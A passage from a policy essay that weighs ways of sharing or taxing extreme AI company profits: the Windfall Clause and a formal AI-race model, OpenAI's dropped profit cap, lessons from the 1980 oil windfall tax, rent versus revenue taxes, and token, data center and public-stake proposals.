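Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* that the pledge would take effect only after wealth had become extremely concentrated. A company earning more than 1% of world output might be powerful enough to overturn the contract or ignore it. O'Keefe and colleagues share this worry. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the firm pay the distributors' legal fees, and giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. These measures all depend on the courts still having power over the firm.

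Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company get that far. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue equal to about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government later broke it up. If they are right, the pledge may never take effect. They would rather spread the gains earlier, for example by widening ownership of AI companies and sharing computing power internationally, though they accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

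Their article understates the pledge. It says a firm earning 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of its profits, but under the illustrative brackets the firm would give away 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits. The objection about timing is still a good one. The brackets could start lower, but that would raise the expected cost of signing, and the pledge is attractive and probably legal because that cost is low.

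### Competition between developers

If only some firms sign the pledge, investors may prefer the others, which can offer higher returns. The more public-spirited firms would then be at a disadvantage. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving distributors shares in the firm instead of cash, and letting new investors buy shares with a prior claim on profits. They concede that a pledge may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

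*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a formal model to reach a more hopeful conclusion. It adapts an earlier model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures how much firms mind losing to each other.

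Suppose there are two firms, *e* is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2 in capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is then worth at most *s* − 0.2 to the rival, while losing is worth 0.5*s*. These values are equal when *s* is 0.4. If the leader were any safer, the rival would reduce its own safety enough to win, so the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

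Now suppose both firms have pledged half the prize to causes, and value each dollar donated at 80% of a dollar kept. Losing matters less to each firm, because half of the winner's prize goes to something the loser also cares about. The rival has less reason to cut corners, so the leader can choose more safety. In the model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*), where *p* is the share pledged and *d* is the loss of value from donating, here 0.2. Safety rises to 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls to 28%. Even though the leader gives away half its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and its rival's from 0.20 to 0.47.

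Bova and colleagues find that such gains are common, and that firms gain more from a pledge when the race is more dangerous. But the pledge has to be large. In the example above, a pledge of about 65% would eliminate the risk, while a pledge of 10%, roughly what the $5 trillion firm would give away, would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. If firms sign before they know who is ahead, only a pledge of the entire prize guarantees full safety.

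The model also assumes that only one firm wins and that a disaster would destroy the prize for every firm. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, which keeps investors from moving to firms that haven't signed but lets one holdout block the arrangement. The most important assumption is that the winner always pays, because in the model a firm that has already won safely gains nothing by handing over the money.

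The safety benefit of a pledge also depends on who receives the money. If each firm's managers can steer the donations, a rival may see the pledge as a huge political fund for someone it dislikes. Losing would then be nearly as bad as it would be without the pledge, and the safety benefit would shrink. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign, which could undermine the benefit that Bova and colleagues found. Agreeing on the recipients in advance would be safer.

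### What has happened to real commitments

No AI firm appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investor returns, which O'Keefe and colleagues cited as a precedent. OpenAI helped fund their report and employed its lead author. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, created a company that could take outside investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

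The cap lasted about six years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a field with many strong competitors. The change took effect that October. The nonprofit received about 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

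The nonprofit gave up a claim to everything above the caps, which might never have been worth anything, in exchange for a stake that has value even if OpenAI is only moderately successful. A 26% share of profits would also exceed what the illustrative Windfall Clause requires unless a firm's profits exceeded about 13% of world output. But the nonprofit gave up the most in the event of an extreme windfall, which is the case the caps were meant for.

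Google has a better record with a smaller promise. Before it sold shares to the public in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year. That promise cost Google little and came due almost immediately, so it is weak evidence of whether a firm would honor a pledge worth hundreds of billions of dollars decades later.

OpenAI's experience is more informative, although it is a single case. The company dropped its cap before any extreme profits arrived, when competition for investment made the cap inconvenient. It could do this partly because the nonprofit that stood to receive the money also controlled the company and could agree to new terms. A Windfall Clause would be harder to renegotiate if the payments were owed to an independent distributor with its own lawyers and no stake in the firm's fundraising. A firm can't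 renegotiate a tax alone, but a legislature can repeal it, as Congress did with the oil tax.

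## How well does the oil tax carry over to AI profits?

The 1980 tax seems to come up rarely in arguments about AI. People who compare AI with oil are usually thinking of the public funds that Alaska and Norway built from oil money. The Bloomberg columnist Andrew Leahey argues that AI companies mine human knowledge, which everyone owns, so taxes on AI should go into a similar fund. In *How to Tax AI Profits*, Poleg wants the United States to treat innovation as Norway treats oil, by setting aside part of the tax revenue from a boom. A New York Times column excerpted on TaxProf Blog reports that Senator Bernie Sanders modeled his proposed AI fund on Alaska's.

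Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) includes a windfall tax but doesn't recommend it over the other 33 options. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel mention AI windfall profits as one possible target, but complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. Curtis Dubay of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls an oil windfall tax a terrible precedent for other industries, including those whose profits jump after a breakthrough, a description that fits AI.

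A government has to collect money before it can put it in a fund. Alaska could charge royalties because the state owned the land under its largest oil fields. In 1980 Congress was taxing oil that mostly belonged to others, so its position was much closer to that of a government trying to tax AI companies.

### Old wells and new models

Much of the gain from decontrol came from wells that companies had already drilled. Some AI income similarly comes from models that developers have already paid to train, and taxing that income can't undo the training. But an oil field can produce for decades, while a leading model may have a better rival within months. A developer that stopped investing would soon have little income to tax. Most AI profit therefore resembles newly discovered oil, which Congress taxed at 30% instead of 70% because it wanted companies to keep exploring.

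The public may have a claim on AI profits for other reasons too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, cite the unauthorized use of millions of copyrighted works, and Ramzanali cites decades of government research spending and tax breaks. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4%, compared with a statutory rate of 21%. In the 1980 debate, supporters of the oil tax also cited the oil industry's low taxes.

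These arguments are about who deserves the money and don't establish that AI profits are economic rent. An oil company has exclusive use of its field, but several AI developers can train on the same public text without using it up, and competition between them may pass most of the benefit to customers. Large rents are more likely if a few firms come to dominate. O'Keefe and colleagues think this could happen because AI has large economies of scale and each additional customer costs little to serve, but they note that economists disagree.

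Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that sharing extreme profits would hardly discourage investment, since such profits are too unlikely to make up much of a firm's present value. An endnote cites contrary evidence from venture capital, where a few enormous successes supply much of the return. AI investment looks a lot like venture capital, so this evidence may matter more than their argument. They admit that any prediction about investment is speculative, but they expect enthusiasm for AI to survive a new tax.

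### What would replace the price of a barrel?

The oil tax depended on a market price and a base price, and AI has no obvious equivalent of either.

The closest AI equivalent to a barrel of oil is a token, the chunk of text that a model reads or writes and the unit by which developers often charge. But tokens from a cheap model and from the best one are very different products. More importantly, the price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall. AI companies grow by selling far more at lower prices, so a tax on price increases above a base would collect nothing, however large their profits became.

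The base could instead be a level of profit. Congress could use a company's past profits, as some wartime taxes did, but a young company with a history of losses would owe tax on nearly all its profit, while Alphabet's past advertising profits could exempt much of its profit from the tax. Congress could also use a normal return on investment, which requires a full record of what each company has invested. The Windfall Clause uses a share of gross world product, which is easy to look up but unrelated to what a particular firm needed to earn.

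### Can AI companies move, or pass the tax on?

An oil field in Texas can't be moved, and a data center can't easily be moved once it is built. But companies can build the next data center elsewhere, and states already compete for them with tax exemptions. The rights to a model are much easier to move, because a company can assign them to a foreign subsidiary and book the profit there. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes taxing the largest multinationals' profits at rising rates worldwide. Unlike the 1980 tax, this would require countries to coordinate.

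Oil producers also couldn't pass the tax on, because refiners could buy untaxed imports. AI companies might be able to, depending on what the tax covers. If it applied only to American developers, customers could switch to untaxed foreign models, so American companies would have to absorb the tax or lose business. If it applied to every model sold in the United States, developers could all raise prices together. Customers would then pay much of the tax, which was meant to come out of the developers' windfall. Some customers could avoid it by downloading a free model and running it on their own computers.

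*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to produce other things. A tax on business use raises costs at each stage of production. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the tax, and so would the software company that supplies the hospital. The oil tax avoided these added costs because it didn't raise the price of oil.

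### What could the government offer?

Lifting oil price controls was an unusually good bargaining chip because it created the gain that Congress taxed, leaving most producers better off even after paying the tax. AI companies don't need similar permission to earn money.

The government does control some things AI companies want, including tax breaks and legal certainty about copyright. Threatening to remove a tax break that companies already have will probably meet more resistance than sharing out a new benefit. On copyright, Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention a 2025 settlement in which people suing the facial recognition company Clearview AI received a 23% stake in it. Congress could conceivably offer something similar on a larger scale, by settling the legal status of training data in return for shares or a tax. But Congress would be bargaining partly with other people's claims, and authors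 might reasonably want the money themselves.

### Revenue, profit or rent

An excise tax on AI could be a fixed charge per token or a percentage of sales. A profits tax would apply to what is left after costs. A rent tax would apply only to what is left after all costs and a normal return on investment. Besedeš, an economist at Georgia Tech, calls Norway's special petroleum tax and Australia's Petroleum Resource Rent Tax the closest working examples. In both, oil companies deduct exploration and investment costs, as well as a normal return, before the tax applies.

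Suppose a company spends $100 million on an AI project and gets all its revenue a year later. Investors could earn 10% elsewhere, so the project has to bring in $110 million to be worthwhile. The tax in each case, in millions of dollars, would be:

| Revenue from the project | 5% revenue tax | 25% profits tax | 25% rent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million (a failure) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| $110 million (just worthwhile) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
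| $180 million (a success) | 9.0 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The revenue tax takes money from the failed project and 55% of the profit on the barely worthwhile one, but only 11% of the profit on the successful one. This is nearly the opposite of what a windfall tax should do. A Tax Policy Center analysis finds the same weakness in oil royalties, which take a smaller share of profits when prices are high. According to the Tax Foundation, Spain's energy windfall tax, which was based on companies' operating revenue, hurt investment in clean energy.

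The profits tax does better, but it still makes the middle project not worth doing. The rent tax doesn't deter that project, and it raises nearly as much from the successful one.

This advantage is weaker when nobody knows in advance which project will succeed. Suppose the company has an even chance of earning $40 million or $180 million. The average is $110 million, so the investment is just worthwhile. Under the rent tax, the company pays $17.5 million if it earns the higher amount and nothing if it earns the lower. Its average revenue after tax falls to $101.25 million, so it shouldn't invest. Meiselman made this complaint about dry holes in 1979. The problem gets worse with longer odds. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1.1 billion and otherwise earns nothing, the average tax is nearly $25 million.

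The government can fix this by sharing the losses. In the even gamble, it would pay the company 25% of the $70 million shortfall, or $17.5 million, if the project failed. This payment exactly offsets the tax on a success, so the gamble is worthwhile again. But paying failed AI companies may be hard to defend to voters. If the government only let companies deduct losses from later profits, Alphabet could use the deduction right away, but a bankrupt startup could never use it.

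A rent tax also needs the most information. A tax on sales needs only sales records and rules for what to count, since a developer selling through a cloud provider might count the customer's whole payment or just its own share. A rent tax needs every cost, the date of each investment and an agreed normal return. For oil, the Tax Policy Center recommends separate accounts for drilling, so that profits from refining stay outside the tax. AI would need a similar boundary, which would be hard to draw at Google, where the same chips and engineers may serve both a chatbot and the search engine. An oil company that sold crude to its own refinery could compare its price with the market price, but there is no comparable check on Google's internal prices for AI.

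Like a rent tax, the American income tax lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, which is worth more than deducting it over several years. Ramzanali counts this provision, called bonus depreciation, among the ways the tax code pays for the AI boom. Companies can also deduct the interest on loans for the equipment, which a pure rent tax wouldn't allow, so the combination can amount to a subsidy. Removing the interest deduction would make the system more like a rent tax, while removing bonus depreciation would put more of the tax burden on ordinary returns.

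### One quarter at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a current example of how much the choice matters. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

A hypothetical 5% revenue tax would have raised $850 million from that quarter. Unless Anthropic had raised its prices, its operating loss would have grown to about $1.4 billion. Neither a tax on operating profit nor the Windfall Clause would have raised anything. A rent tax would also have raised nothing, and the company would have had more costs to deduct from future income.

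Those deductions could last a long time. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue is growing so fast that covering them should take much less time than that, but a rent tax might still collect little from the company for years. That would be appropriate if the spending never pays off, but it would frustrate a government that needs money sooner.

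A tax on AI profits would also depend on how profit is defined. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes. It had made an operating profit in the previous quarter.

Revenue is easier to measure than profit but no easier to predict. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the same 5% tax would have raised $70 million that quarter. While the 1980 forecasts of what the oil tax would raise were far too high, a 2025 forecast for an AI revenue tax could easily have been far too low.

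### Token and data center taxes

Several proposals would collect money without waiting for profits. Sanders introduced his public ownership bill on June 18, 2026. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act followed later in the summer, and Senator Ron Wyden released a draft plan on data centers on August 6. None appears to have become law, and the lack of profits may be one reason. A Bipartisan Policy Center analyst quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (2026) said very high AI profits could be a signal for policymakers to act.

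Casar's bill would put an excise tax on tokens and use the money for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin objects that a token is hard to define (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*). Each developer decides how to divide text into tokens, so a developer could reduce a flat per-token tax by making its tokens longer. Congress could tax the sale price instead, but that would be a revenue tax, with the faults described above.

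Supporters can reply that a token tax is meant to replace lost payroll taxes rather than capture windfalls. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes only $404 billion. If AI replaces many workers, payroll tax revenue will fall while token use rises, whether or not AI companies make money. This is a good reason to look for revenue outside payroll, but a broad consumption tax could also provide it. The Tax Foundation favors moving toward taxing consumption however AI develops, and warns against designing taxes for outlandish scenarios.

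Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) also describes proposals for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. Electricity is much easier to measure than tokens, but it has little to do with profit. A company with efficient chips and high prices could owe less than a struggling rival. Supporters can answer that data centers impose costs on their neighbors, and that a charge for those costs should follow electricity use. The tax makes sense as a way to pay for strained power grids, but it is weaker as a windfall tax than the 1980 tax, which at least rose and fell with the price of oil.

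Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for electricity at qualifying data centers in July 2025, according to Marsden (2026) in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*. Wyden's draft would also remove a tax break, by ending bonus depreciation for data centers, and would add a new excise tax to help affected communities and workers, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Leddy found that experts across the political spectrum kept returning to neutrality, the idea that the tax code should treat AI like other investments. Ending a tax break that only data centers get fits that idea better than denying them bonus depreciation that other industries keep.

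### A public stake

Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public half of each leading AI company through a one-time tax paid in shares (Bramwell 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). The idea came from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who wrote for the LPE Project that Sanders had put it into practice.

A stake doesn't require Congress to define a windfall or forecast profits, because the public owns half of whatever the company makes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that the government wouldn't have to wait for a company to become profitable, and that shares cover its worldwide business, which solves much of the problem of profits moving abroad. Applied to Anthropic, the tax would bring in no cash from the third quarter, but the public would own half of whatever came later.

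People who already own shares would lose half their claim on the company, but the tax need not deter new investment. Later investors would buy at a price that reflected the public's stake, so a new project could still earn them a normal return. That holds only if they believe the tax won't be repeated. Schelling's warning about bygones applies more strongly here than it did to oil, because the tax would take so much at once. Companies founded afterward would escape the tax unless Congress repeated it, which would confirm investors' fears.

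Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect lawsuits claiming that a tax paid in shares takes private property. If the lawsuits succeeded, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, and the plan would raise little or nothing. Opponents could also call it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments already accept some taxes in property, and that the scope of the rule on direct taxes is unsettled. The Supreme Court upheld the oil tax as an excise, so its decision offers limited support for a tax paid in shares.

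A government that owns half of a company also has reasons to protect it from competitors and regulators, which creates a risk of corruption. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the danger is smaller when the public holds modest stakes across a whole industry, but their reply doesn't apply well to a government that owns half of a few leading companies.

Taking shares instead of cash also exposes the public to losses. If a company is worth $1 trillion when the tax takes effect, the public's half is worth $500 billion. If the company's value later falls by 60%, that half is worth $200 billion. The public would still be better off than with no tax, since it paid nothing for the shares, but worse off than if it had collected $500 billion in cash. A government that had planned its spending around the higher figure would face a shortfall, as would one that had relied on the 1980 oil forecast.

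A public stake could also lose value just as tax revenue fell. California's projected tax revenue over a three-year period has risen by $53 billion since the 2025 budget, according to an analysis by the state Senate Republican Fiscal Office that Marsden cites, and the increase reflects strong capital gains from the AI boom. If AI shares crashed, that revenue would fall too. But if AI companies prospered by replacing workers, the stake would gain value as payroll tax revenue declined. A public stake is therefore better insurance against AI companies prospering at workers' expense than against the AI boom collapsing.
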